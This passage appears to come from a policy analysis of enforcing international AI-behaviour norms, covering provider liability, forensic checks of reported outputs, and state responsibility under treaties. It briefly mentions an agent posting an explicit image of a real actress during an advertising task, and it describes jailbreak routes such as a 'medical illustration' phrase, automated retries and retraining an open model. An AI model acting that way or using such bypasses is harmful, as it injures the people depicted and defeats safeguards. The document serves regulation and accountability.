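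The number of other users also matters. If they send the editor a million such requests a day, once each, a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 produces 200 forbidden images a day without anyone retrying. The provider then has a problem with ordinary misuse and can't blame it on one determined person.

#### A known bypass left open for three months

A researcher reports that the editor undresses anyone if the user calls the result a "medical illustration". The provider confirms the report but does nothing, and the phrase still works three months later.

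Before the report, the provider could perhaps have argued that its safeguards matched the state of the art and that nobody would have expected this phrase. Now the misuse is certain, and anyone can reproduce it. The provider could have blocked the phrase on its own servers within days. The article sets no deadline for corrections, but three months of inaction is difficult to defend by any reasonable standard. If the provider had repaired the bypass twice and users had kept finding variants, the authority would have to judge how good the repairs were.

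The ban covers *placing on the market* and *putting into service*, which the Act defines as first making a system available and supplying it for first use. A provider could therefore argue that its editor was adequate at release and that later neglect doesn't change that. The likely answer is that a system whose provider doesn't act on reports never had the safeguards "to correct" misuse that the article requires. Drafters of an international norm could avoid this argument by stating that the duty to repair lasts as long as the provider offers the system.

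Norms should also cover providers that avoid finding out about misuse. A norm that counts only "observed or reported" misuse gives a provider some reason not to look at its records and to make reporting difficult. The norm could also count misuse that the provider would have observed with reasonable monitoring.

#### A user who retrains an open model

The provider now publishes the editor's weights. A user retrains the model on thousands of sexual images until it no longer refuses, then makes the forbidden material at home.

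Retraining is the clearest example of a significant technical modification, so the original provider is probably not in breach if its own version had adequate safeguards. The private user is subject to criminal law. A user who publishes the retrained model under a new name becomes a provider under the Act's definition, which also covers systems supplied free of charge. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) asked for this division in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief on the draft ban, so that whoever removes the protection answers for the new system.

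The result changes if the safeguards are easy to remove. If the only safeguard is a separate filter that takes up one line of code, it would be odd to call deleting it a significant modification. A provider that plans to release a model openly should therefore rely on measures within the model, such as removing sexual images from the training data. Users can undo those measures too, but only with further training.

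The hardest case involves three parties: the original provider, a person who puts real work into retraining the model and publishes the changes as a small add-on file, and a thousand users who each load the file in two minutes. The add-on's author seems the right person to hold responsible, but may be anonymous or live outside the EU. The original provider can't recall its model, but it can make the next version harder to retrain and ask hosting sites to take the add-on down. Under the recital, an authority could reasonably expect the provider to do both once someone has reported the file.

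#### A provider's own agent

In the last case, the provider uses its own agent to prepare an advertising campaign. Nobody asks for anything sexual, but the agent generates an explicit image of a real actress and posts it.

The rule fits this case worst, even though there is no user to blame. The company is both deployer and provider, but it isn't in breach as a deployer because it didn't use the agent for that purpose. The provider test can still apply, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. But the authority would have to show that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and an agent's strange decision during a long task may be neither. If the agent was still under development, the provider could also cite the recital's statement that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing technical capabilities.

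This would be a serious gap for an agent that attacks computers, because one act can do great harm even if nobody can make the agent repeat it. An international norm should impose a stricter duty on providers for agents they run themselves. The provider chose the task, the tools and the permissions, and it could have required a person to approve risky steps. A duty of result is fairer here than in a public chat service, where strangers choose the requests.

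Responsibility should fall on whoever controls the agent, who is not always its developer. In AISI's July exercise, for example, the institute ran the agents without the developers' filters, so holding only the developers responsible would have ignored much of the cause.

### Does the rule punish providers for jailbreaks?

AlgorithmWatch, the human rights organization in Berlin and Zurich where Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann work, supported the ban but worried that it would make providers liable for every jailbreak. Their April 2026 brief argues that nobody can rule out jailbreaks completely and that users trade new methods in online forums. They wanted the ban to exempt systems that people can bypass only with "considerable effort", and they feared that a broader ban would harm open-source developers.

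The final text meets part of this concern by requiring a lack of adequate safeguards before a general image tool falls under the ban. But it draws the line at significant technical modification, and the two tests can give different answers:

| Way around the safeguards | Considerable effort? | Significant technical modification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the request once | No | No |
| 5,000 retries by a program | Arguable | No |
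| A new jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours | Yes | No |
| Loading someone else's add-on | No | Arguable |
| Retraining the model | Yes | Yes |

AlgorithmWatch's test would immediately clear the provider of responsibility for the expert's jailbreak. Under the Act, the provider would have to argue either that the method was not reasonably foreseeable or that safeguards that hold for seven hours are adequate even though they eventually fail. It would probably win, since the recital requires only a sufficient reduction. But it couldn't be certain of winning, and a small open-source developer may not be able to take that risk.

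There is good reason not to let the expert's seven hours of work excuse the provider permanently, because the provider would then have no reason to fix the weakness once others could copy the method. A new jailbreak of a hosted service is better judged by the effort it took, until the method becomes known and the provider's response becomes the better test. For open models, the amount of technical modification matters more because the provider no longer controls the copies.

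### "Reasonable and adequate"

A more basic objection is that nobody can tell in advance what "reasonable and adequate" means. In March, Seck and Maier criticized drafts of the ban for giving too little detail on which measures would suffice. They expected providers to interpret effectiveness differently, and wanted the law to require explanations detailed enough for independent technologists to test the claims. The law firm TaylorWessing, quoted by 444, thinks the ban can cover everyday image generators if users can predictably get them to produce such content and protection is lacking. Many companies therefore have to guess whether they comply.

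Defenders of the wording can reply that any fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. A filter that was excellent in 2024 may be useless against the methods of 2026. A general standard also lets an authority expect more from a network with hundreds of millions of users than from a two-person company, and courts have long applied such standards to doctors and engineers. The recital makes the standard somewhat more specific by requiring safeguards to reflect the state of the art and to work. Without the second condition, an industry with uniformly poor filters would meet the standard.

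This reply is fairly convincing within the EU, where one set of courts can settle the meaning over time, but much less so between states that share no such courts. Each government could declare its own companies' safeguards adequate and its rivals' inadequate without being plainly wrong.

States could reduce the problem by tying the standard to measurements. They could presume that a provider's safeguards are adequate if its service stays within the agreed violation rate and takes at least the agreed minimum effort to jailbreak. A provider that missed either limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate anyway. The presumption would not protect a provider that knew of a working bypass and failed to fix it within a set time, such as the 14 days suggested earlier.

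Providers would then have a strong incentive to do well on the tests and little incentive to do more. Secret test questions and the exception for known bypasses would reduce this problem, but some providers would still do only the minimum. That seems acceptable, because rival governments could apply the rule to the same facts and reach the same verdict.

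## Investigating a single reported output

Many accusations will start with a single reply rather than a sample of replies. Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen and says they asked an ordinary question. Another state then files a complaint. Investigators have to find out whether the reply is genuine, what input the model received before writing it, how many attempts it took, and whether the model would write it again.

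### From a screenshot to the full input

Anyone can fake a screenshot by editing a web page's text before capturing it, so investigators should ask for the conversation itself. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) describes how OpenAI's chatbot saves registered users' conversations and offers a public link to each one. This is a Munich court's ruling in GEMA v OpenAI, a lawsuit over song lyrics brought by the German music collecting society.

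Even a genuine chat record can leave out part of the model's input. GEMA's lawyers got some of the lyrics from custom agents, which are copies of the chatbot with their own standing instructions. The lawyers had switched off web search and told these agents that they were experts in song lyrics and could reproduce all lyrics correctly. A screenshot of the chat may not show the instructions or the search setting.

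Investigators need the system prompt, the user's saved preferences, any uploaded files, all earlier messages, and whatever the model read through its tools. They also need the model version, the filters, the temperature, and the *seed*, which is the starting value for the random numbers used to select tokens. The same seed always gives the same series of numbers.

Complainants often can't supply these. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly because some generated images carried imitations of Getty's watermarks. Getty submitted 26 such images from real use, but knew the full prompt for only 8 and the generator version for only 6. The missing versions mattered because Getty had to prove its case separately for each version.

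### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose the pathogen reply is genuine, but the complainant sent the same question 10,000 times to get it. One violation in 10,000 independent attempts gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.00025% to 0.056%, entirely below the example norm's limit of 0.1%. After fewer attempts, the same reply would mean something else:

| Attempts | Sample rate | 95% interval | Compared with 0.1% |
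| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% | above |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 45% | above |
| 100 | 1% | 0.025% to 5.4% | undetermined |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | undetermined |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.00025% to 0.056% | below |

(The intervals assume that the complainant chose the number of attempts in advance. For someone who stopped at the first violation, on attempt 10,000, the upper end is about 0.037%. Repeats of one question also don't represent the reference use, so the last column shows only how the arithmetic works.)

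If the complainant hides the number of attempts, any row in the table could apply, and the reply shows only that the model has a nonzero chance of producing it.

A single reported reply doesn't show how often a model gives forbidden answers, even if the complainant is honest and asked only once. If a million people each ask a question that has a 1 in a million chance of a forbidden answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it. That person complains, while the people who got refusals don't report them. Investigators should therefore treat the reported reply as a reason to test the model, and calculate the rate of forbidden answers only from new replies.

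The number of attempts became an issue in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, claiming that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. The motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), claimed that one exhibit took "tens of thousands of attempts" and exploited a bug. OpenAI also objected that the newspaper hadn't disclosed which parameters it used, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*.

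The newspaper replied that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to get the model to produce the rest (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024)). Both accounts could be true, since a simple prompt may succeed only once in many tries.

OpenAI's figure is also weaker evidence for its case than it seems. The lawsuit's exhibits contained hundreds of near-verbatim copies. If 200 of them came from the attempts that OpenAI mentions, the success rate was at least 0.2%, even if there were 99,000 attempts. That is twice the example norm's limit, but the newspaper chose its requests to get copies, so the rate doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces them.

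### Rerunning the input, then changing it

Once investigators have the full input, they can send it many times with the same settings. If possible, they should do this before telling the provider about the complaint. By the end of the Getty trial, Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples of copied photographs, and Getty dropped that part of its claim. Blocking them was reasonable, but anyone who reran those prompts afterwards would have learned little about the earlier system. A provider should keep the version that a complaint concerns so that investigators can still test it.

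If 300 of 1,000 reruns produce the pathogen instructions, the reported reply was a typical result of this input, and it doesn't matter how many times the complainant tried. If none do, the chance of this input producing them is probably below 0.3%. The complainant may then have been lucky, tried many times, left out part of the input, or used a different version of the model.

Reruns can't show whether the fault lies in this one wording. To find out, investigators can write 1,000 rewordings of the question and collect one reply to each:

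| Original wording | Rewordings | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| often a violation | often a violation | The model or its filters fail on this kind of request |
| often a violation | almost never | One phrasing slips through |
| almost never | often a violation | The complaint understates a wider problem |
| almost never | almost never | A rare event, or a missing part of the input |

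The third row is a real possibility, as Angell and colleagues' reworded requests showed.

Stable Diffusion users ran a rough version of this test in 2022. One user reported that images of "vector art" had a watermark from iStock, which Getty owns. Another repeated the prompt and found that when they added a phrase, only one image had the logo. The judge counted such observations among the persuasive evidence about the early versions.

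A fault that appears with only one phrasing of a prompt is unlikely to put a service over a limit on how often it breaks the norm, but any deadline for repairs starts once the provider knows about the fault.

### When exact replay fails

Investigators can't rely on proving that a reply is genuine by having the model write it again, word for word. The same input, settings and seed should reproduce the reply in principle, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that repeated runs often differ even with a fixed seed, because of the hardware and software. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee a match either. Thinking Machines got 80 different replies to one prompt at that setting.

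Replaying a prompt can produce a different reply because of rounding differences that depend on the server's load, which an outsider can't recreate afterwards. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply may have little in common with the original. So a failed replay doesn't prove that the reported output was forged.

Providers could make exact replay possible by fixing the order of the calculations, but this slows the model down. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes generating tokens quickly in the usual way, then checking them with a second calculation by the same model. If the two results disagree, the system corrects the text from the point where they differ.

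Another approach is to check the reported reply instead of generating a new one. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token that a provider returned with the token that a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. Applied to a complaint, the method would work as follows:

1. Investigators give the trusted copy the full input and the recorded settings.
2. At each position in the reported reply, the copy calculates which token the seed should have selected.
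3. It then continues from the reported token, even if that differs from its own choice, so one small rounding difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
4. Investigators count the mismatches and compare them with the number that rounding normally causes.

A forger who doesn't know the seed would be very unlikely to pass. Even if each token in a forged 300-token reply had a 90% chance of matching, all 300 would match only about once in 50 trillion tries. The same comparison could show that a provider used another model or misstated its system prompt. In the paper's tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

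The method was built to check providers' work, not to settle complaints, and it needs the model's weights and the true seed. A provider could disown a genuine reply by giving a false seed, so it should have to commit to the seed in advance, for example by giving the user a hash of the seed with each reply.

Signed replies would be simpler. The provider's server would attach a code to each reply, calculated with a secret key from the input, the reply, the time and the settings. Anyone could check the code with a matching public key, and changing a single word would make the check fail. The different kinds of evidence establish different things:

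| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | What the complainant claims to have seen | Whether it is genuine |
| Saved conversation or shared link | That the service stored this conversation | Hidden instructions and other attempts |
| Signed reply | That the provider's server issued it for this input | Attempts in other conversations |
| Provider's logs | Settings, seed and attempts by each account | Whether the logs are complete |
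| Comparison with a trusted copy | Whether the stated model and settings fit the reply | Who was at fault |
| Reruns | How often the violation occurs now | How often it occurred before an update |

### The accused party holds the logs

The provider's logs are the best evidence of how many attempts an account made, but the provider may be the accused. It can delete an inconvenient conversation, search its records badly, or disclose only the attempts that make the complainant look manipulative.

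Courts can order disclosure. In its judgment against OpenAI, LG München I ordered the company to tell GEMA the number and extent of the infringing acts and the revenue from them. A court can also count missing evidence against the party that should have supplied it, though usually only if the accuser has already produced some evidence. Getty asked the judge to hold it against Stability that one of its employees hadn't testified. She refused because the other evidence pointed against Getty's claim, but accepted that it might have been appropriate if Getty had first made out a basic case. An AI agreement could adopt the same principle, so that if reruns reproduce the violation and the provider's logs for that day are missing, investigators could accept the complainant's account of the attempts.

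Full access to the logs would expose people who have nothing to do with the complaint. In the *New York Times* case, a magistrate judge in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over the company's objection that this would invade its users' privacy. Removing names doesn't fully protect users, since they may identify themselves in what they write.

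Investigating a single reply requires much less access to user data. Investigators can read the complainant's account with that person's consent. For other users, the provider can search for the same request on its own premises, under supervision, and report only how many people sent it and how many received a reply that broke the norm.

Investigators can estimate how common the violation is by drawing a random sample of outputs. Nobody did this in the Getty case, where Stability held over 243 million images that users had generated. Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty's lawyers dropped their request for the images. The judge later held this against Getty, which could have taken a sample. If transfer time depends only on the number of images, transferring 20,000 would have taken about two minutes.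 If none of those had carried a watermark, the rate among all the images would probably have been below 0.015%.

Hashes could protect both the evidence and users' privacy. Each day, the provider would deposit a hash of every conversation with an outside body, which couldn't read the conversations. If the provider later altered a conversation, it would no longer match its hash. If a user deleted a conversation, the remaining hash would prove that it had existed, but not what it contained, so the agreement would still need a minimum time for keeping conversations under complaint.

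### How two courts weighed provoked outputs

OpenAI told the Munich court that GEMA had provoked the lyrics by testing its prompts several times and by presenting the agents as experts. To show that users can steer a model toward almost any text, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 small tasks. One task was to give a synonym for "without breath", and another was to multiply 6 by 6. The combined answers contained lines from two of the nine songs in the case.

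The riddle did not persuade the court. The judges considered its 13 tasks, which practically dictate the answer, very different from GEMA's questions, such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" GEMA also had further outputs for all nine songs, some from requests for guitar chords, so it had in effect rerun and varied its prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, but accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output.

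The court also ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. This reasoning is convincing and explains why the number of attempts mattered so little. Suppose a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time. It would get 50 words in a row right about once in $10^{15}$ tries, so even 10,000 attempts wouldn't explain a match. A long copied text is therefore evidence about the model however many attempts it took, unlike an insult or a piece of careless advice, which a model can produce by chance.

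A week earlier, in November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a different question, which was whether Getty had shown that each version of Stable Diffusion had probably produced at least one watermarked image for a user in the United Kingdom. This standard was close to allowing no watermarks at all, because Stability hadn't argued that a small number should be ignored. But the images had to come from real use, so the court gave little weight to prompts that no real user would write.

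For the early versions, Getty succeeded at least in part. Stability conceded that watermarks had appeared, and users had got them with simple prompts such as "photo of two girls hugging". Stability's own tests, one with 1,000 prompts and another with 525, had produced at most one image with distorted watermarks. The judge rightly refused to treat this as proof that users never got any. If a generator puts watermarks on 1 in 10,000 images, a test of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of finding none, but about 24,000 out of 243 million images would have them.

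Getty's claim failed for two later versions. Its experiments had produced a few watermarked images, but mostly by copying captions from Getty's website word for word, and it had no evidence that real users did this. Getty argued that users throw such images away. The judge found the lack of complaints striking, since users had complained online about watermarks from the earlier versions. It is reasonable to infer from a lack of complaints that users aren't getting an output if that output is a harmless nuisance. The same inference would be unsafe for pathogen instructions, because someone who wanted them wouldn't report getting them.

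The rulings are consistent if investigators ask what the norm limits. Contrived prompts prove little when the norm limits behavior in ordinary use, as in London. But they are the right test when the norm sets a minimum resistance to manipulation, provided the tester reports how much effort they took. OpenAI's riddle would prove little under either kind of norm, because the user had already supplied the content.

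Neither ruling is final. The Munich case has gone to the Higher Regional Court, and the Bavarian legal database lists no decision from it yet. In London, the Court of Appeal has accepted an appeal on whether the model itself is an infringing copy, which is a separate issue from the prompts, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. In its *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), Munich Regional Court I also ordered another provider, the music generator Suno, to stop reproducing five works and the refrain of a sixth without permission, including in altered form.

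### Chance, manipulation, tampering or a faulty update

A provider that accepts a reply as genuine may still offer an innocent explanation. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the outputs or in the provider's records:

| Explanation | Pattern in the outputs | Records that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | Rare, spread over many users and dates, equally rare in reruns | No change to the system around that time |
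| User manipulation | Follows disguised or repeated requests, while plain ones fail | Full inputs and number of attempts |
| Unauthorized change | Starts suddenly for many users and stops when someone reverses it | An edit without the required approval, and the account that made it |
| Faulty update | Also starts and stops suddenly | An approved release and the tests before it |

On 14 May 2025, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

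The outputs alone rule out chance and user manipulation. Suppose Grok normally brought up South Africa unprompted in 1 of every 100,000 replies. The probability of finding three such replies in a random sample of 20 would be about 1 in a trillion. Someone who asks about baseball isn't trying to manipulate a chatbot into discussing South Africa.

But the outputs can't show whether the change was unauthorized, because a prompt that management had approved would have produced the same replies. Only the edit history, the approval records and interviews with staff could settle the question, and xAI controlled access to all of these. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It didn't say what happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'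 due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. The explanation is weaker the second time even if it is true, because the company already knew that its controls could fail. After the May incident, xAI promised further checks and published Grok's system prompts. Publication helps outsiders notice official changes, but they also need a way to verify that the published prompt is the one in use.

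In the July episode, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. Musk first said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts. Days later, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said the update had been active for about 16 hours and had made Grok too likely to echo other users' posts. Both explanations can be true, since a faulty update can make a system easier to manipulate.

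Investigators could test xAI's explanation by sending the same posts to Grok with and without the updated code. If the violations appeared only with the update, it was a necessary part of the cause, and blaming the users would leave out the provider's contribution. If they appeared just as often without it, xAI's explanation would be wrong. The investigators would need the old code and the surrounding posts, so the provider has to preserve both as soon as a complaint arrives.

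## When a provider's failure becomes a state's breach

A treaty on AI behavior would bind states, but most models belong to companies. If inspectors find that a provider has exceeded the limit of 1 in 1,000, that alone doesn't show that a state broke the treaty. They must also establish what the treaty required of the provider's *home state* (the state that agreed to regulate it) and whether that state complied.

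### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

*State responsibility* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, sets out the general rules. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 12 defines a breach as an act that does not conform to what the obligation requires. Under Article 3, national law doesn't excuse a breach, so a state couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its own legislation allows 5 violations in 1,000.

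Private conduct is normally not attributable to a state. The main exceptions, applied to AI, are:

| Situation | Is the model's output the state's conduct? | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ministry runs the chatbot | Yes | 4 |
| A law empowers a company to decide visa applications with a model | Yes, for the visa decisions | 5 |
| A ministry orders a provider to switch off a filter | Yes, for what follows from the order | 8 |
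| A government adopts a company's outputs as its own | Yes, to the extent that it adopts them | 11 |
| A government owns the provider but leaves it alone | No | 8 |
| A government only regulates the provider | No | none |

Owning a provider isn't enough to make a state responsible for its failure, because international law treats companies as separate from their owners. The commentary in *State responsibility* cites a state-owned oil company that seized property. The seizure was not attributable to the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

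Funding and equipping a group also doesn't make a state responsible for everything the group does. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over the contras, rebels the US government had funded and supplied. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but said that responsibility for the contras' abuses would require proof that it had effective control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", though it was deciding a different legal question. A government that subsidizes a provider and supplies its chips is therefore not responsible for every reply the provider's model gives.

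Suppose instead that a government orders a provider to make its chatbot defend official policy, and the change also makes the chatbot insult ethnic minorities. Under the commentary, the state's responsibility for unauthorized conduct depends on whether the conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Insults that result directly from the ordered change would probably count as incidental. If so, the violations are the state's own, and it can't defend itself by arguing that it supervised the provider well. The order would be hard to prove, because the replies look the same whether a minister or a careless engineer caused them.

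### When a breach starts and ends

No single violation exceeds a permitted rate by itself, but a series of violations can. Article 15 of *State responsibility* covers breaches made up of a series of acts that are wrongful only in aggregate. The breach occurs with the act that completes the series, but it then extends back to the first act. Suppose a ministry runs the example service at a violation rate of 0.2%. At 100 million requests a day, the norm permits 9 million violations in a 90-day quarter. The ministry reaches that limit at the end of day 45. Once it exceeds the limit, it is in breach from day 1.

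When a private company runs the service, the state's obligation is to prevent the company from exceeding the limit. Under Article 14, a breach of such an obligation begins when the event occurs and lasts as long as the event continues. In the commentary's example, the Trail Smelter case, the breach lasted as long as the smelter's air pollution did. A state that negligently lets a provider exceed the limit for six months is therefore in breach for six months.

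If a model helps someone build a weapon, fixing it the next day wouldn't undo the harm, so even a short breach can be grave. Similarly, the commentary notes that a failure to keep information from being published may not be a continuing breach, because publication can defeat the purpose of the obligation.

Article 14 also leaves a gap, because a state with no AI law and no inspectors has not yet breached a duty of prevention if its provider happens to stay below the limit. A treaty can close this gap by separately requiring states to legislate, test and report.

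### What a state owes for a private provider

The same problem arises in deep-seabed mining. A company may explore the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and that state has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this phrase in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

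The Chamber held that the state owes *due diligence*, a duty of conduct that requires it to use adequate means and its best possible efforts. The state does not have to guarantee that the company complies. The Chamber reasoned that holding a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, but that excusing the state simply because the violator is private would also be unsatisfactory.

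Due diligence becomes stricter as the risk grows, and measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate as knowledge advances. A state must therefore supervise a model more closely if it could help with a pathogen than if it might be rude. ITLOS also required states to adopt laws and administrative measures, which can include active supervision. A contract between the state and the company isn't enough, since other states may be unable to see it or rely on it. The same objection applies to an AI company's private pledge to its government.

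The ICJ had interpreted due diligence similarly in the 2010 Pulp Mills case, in which Argentina sued Uruguay over mills on a river the two countries share. The court said that due diligence includes controlling private operators and enforcing the rules vigilantly. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission before authorizing the mills, and that information from the companies couldn't replace notice from the state. But it did not find that Uruguay had broken its duties to prevent pollution.

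McIntyre's *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* explains that the court linked notification to due diligence. However, according to ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, the court did not accept Argentina's argument that a procedural failure necessarily breaches the duty to prevent harm. An AI treaty could likewise separate the duty to report from the duty to prevent harm. A state that learns of an excess and stays silent would breach its duty to report, even if it otherwise supervised the provider properly.

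The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change requires much the same of states. Foster lists the required measures as legislation, administrative procedures, enforcement and enough vigilance to make the system work. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* quotes the court's requirement that the rules cover private operators and come with effective monitoring.

### A provider at twice the permitted rate

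Suppose the example service has a violation rate of 0.2%, and a treaty body wants to know whether the home state was diligent. It would look for the following:

| The state's task | What it should have done | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require | Put the limit, regular tests and penalties into law | Legislation in force at the time |
| Monitor | Test the service itself or check the provider's tests | Samples, grading records, staff and budget |
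| Correct | Order a repair, set a deadline and test again | Dated orders and the new results |

The treaty body can measure the quality of the monitoring. If the regulator samples 20,000 replies each quarter and requires proof of excess, it has a 96% chance of detecting a rate of 0.2%. With 1,000 replies, the chance is 14%, and a year of such tests would miss the excess more than half the time. A state that chose the smaller sample could truthfully report that it tested every quarter and found nothing. The treaty should therefore specify what excess a national test must be able to detect and with what probability.

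The same provider failure can put one state in breach and not another. A state has probably met its obligation if its regulator finds the excess in its regular test, orders a repair and confirms that the repair worked. A state has not met its obligation if the regulator's office has no staff, even if the law is excellent.

Under a due diligence standard, finding and correcting an excess is evidence in the state's favor. Making the state guarantee the result would be simpler, but every excess the regulator found would then put its own government in breach, which would give the regulator a reason not to look. Many people will still think due diligence too lenient, because the harm is the same whether or not the state was diligent, and a government could hide a lax policy behind impressive paperwork. Judging the regulator by the detection rate of its tests and the speed of its corrections is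 a better safeguard against that than requiring a guarantee.

ITLOS held that a sponsoring state is liable for damage only if someone proves that the state's own failure caused it. Under that rule, a state whose regulator did no tests would owe nothing for a harmful reply that came from a new jailbreak no reasonable test would have found. If the company was also unable to pay, victims could go uncompensated. ITLOS suggested a trust fund for such cases. An AI treaty should allow a finding of breach without proof of damage, as general international law does, because the effects of a reply are often impossible to trace.

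Providers might also move to whichever state inspects them least. The Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" and generally expected rich and poor states to meet the same obligations. An AI treaty has to specify which state is a company's home state, even when its headquarters, owners and servers are in three different countries. The seabed rules base sponsorship on nationality and effective control, and can require two sponsors. Sponsors of the same company are jointly liable unless the rules provide otherwise, which gives each a reason to check on the other.

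### Ordinary and material breaches

A state that breaches a treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage. A *material* breach can also allow other states to suspend the treaty. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a breach as material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. AALCO, an organization of Asian and African states, reproduces this definition.

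The definition concerns the importance of the provision and sets no numerical threshold for the violation. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision meets the definition. If it does, any negligent excess above 0.1% might threaten the whole agreement. Statistical certainty doesn't solve this problem, because a large enough sample can prove a tiny excess. With 20 million replies, inspectors could easily prove that a service with a rate of 0.105% is above the limit, but nobody should abandon a treaty over so small an excess.

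The drafters could instead agree in advance on what they will presume to be material. The cases below assume that the state failed in its own duties:

| Facts | Proposed classification |
| --- | --- |
| A rate of 0.12% for one quarter, followed by a repair | Ordinary |
| A rate of 0.2% that a negligent regulator missed for a year | Ordinary, with closer inspection afterwards |
| A confidence interval entirely above 1%, still there two quarters after a finding | Material |
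| A rate of 0.12%, with a safer system secretly supplied to inspectors | Material |
| An order to remove the safeguards against weapons requests | Material, whatever the overall rate |
| An announcement that the state will no longer apply the limit | Material, as repudiation |

For a sample of 20,000 replies, the third row requires about 230 violations, compared with 30 for an ordinary excess. Concealment matters more than the rate because the other parties can tolerate a small excess they know about, but they can't rely on any result from a state that tampers with the tests.

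A material breach of a multilateral treaty doesn't always free the other parties from it. A provision printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), lets any other party suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. This could apply to a ban on agents that attack foreign networks, since a state that restrains its agents while a rival releases its own may be in danger. It doesn't apply to a norm against insults, because one country's rude chatbots give no other country a reason to permit its own.

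### How nuclear inspectors reach a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to draw conclusions about states from uncertain measurements. Its inspectors compare a plant's records of nuclear material with their own measurements. The two rarely match exactly because every measurement has some error, so planners choose in advance how likely inspectors should be to detect a diversion of a given size and how often they may raise a false alarm.

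In an invented example, a plant should hold 1,000 kilograms of material, and the measurement has a standard error of 2 kilograms. If inspectors investigate whenever more than 3.3 kilograms appear to be missing, they raise a false alarm in 5% of tests. They detect a loss of 6 kilograms 91% of the time, but a loss of 1 kilogram only 13% of the time.

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first investigate, and can measure again, look for errors in the records and ask the state to explain. If they conclude that the state has not complied, the agency's director general takes the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member governments. The Board can call on the state to correct the breach and can report the state to the UN Security Council. Its decision is political as well as technical, because governments vote with their alliances in mind.

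The IAEA also limits its conclusions to what it has checked. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that year's material in *selected* facilities in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had remained in peaceful use or had left safeguards as agreed. An AI inspectorate should likewise clear only the services and versions it tested. The IAEA says it now puts more emphasis on the "State as a whole". This approach is also useful for AI, because a state could keep its best-known provider within the limit while neglecting the others.

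The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. Nuclear material doesn't disappear, so a real shortage means that some of it went somewhere. A forbidden reply leaves no shortage in any inventory, and copying a model's weights doesn't remove the original. A model's violation rate also depends on what users ask, and nothing similar affects the amount of plutonium in a store. Unlike weighing metal, measuring that rate requires inspectors to agree on a grader first and to start again after a software update.

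Missing plutonium may mean that a government is secretly building a weapon, while an excess of violations usually suggests that a company was careless. Accusing a state on the basis of a high violation rate alone would therefore be even less justified than in the nuclear case. AI inspectors can still keep a statistical alarm, a technical inquiry and a decision about the state separate, as nuclear inspectors do.

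### From notice to response

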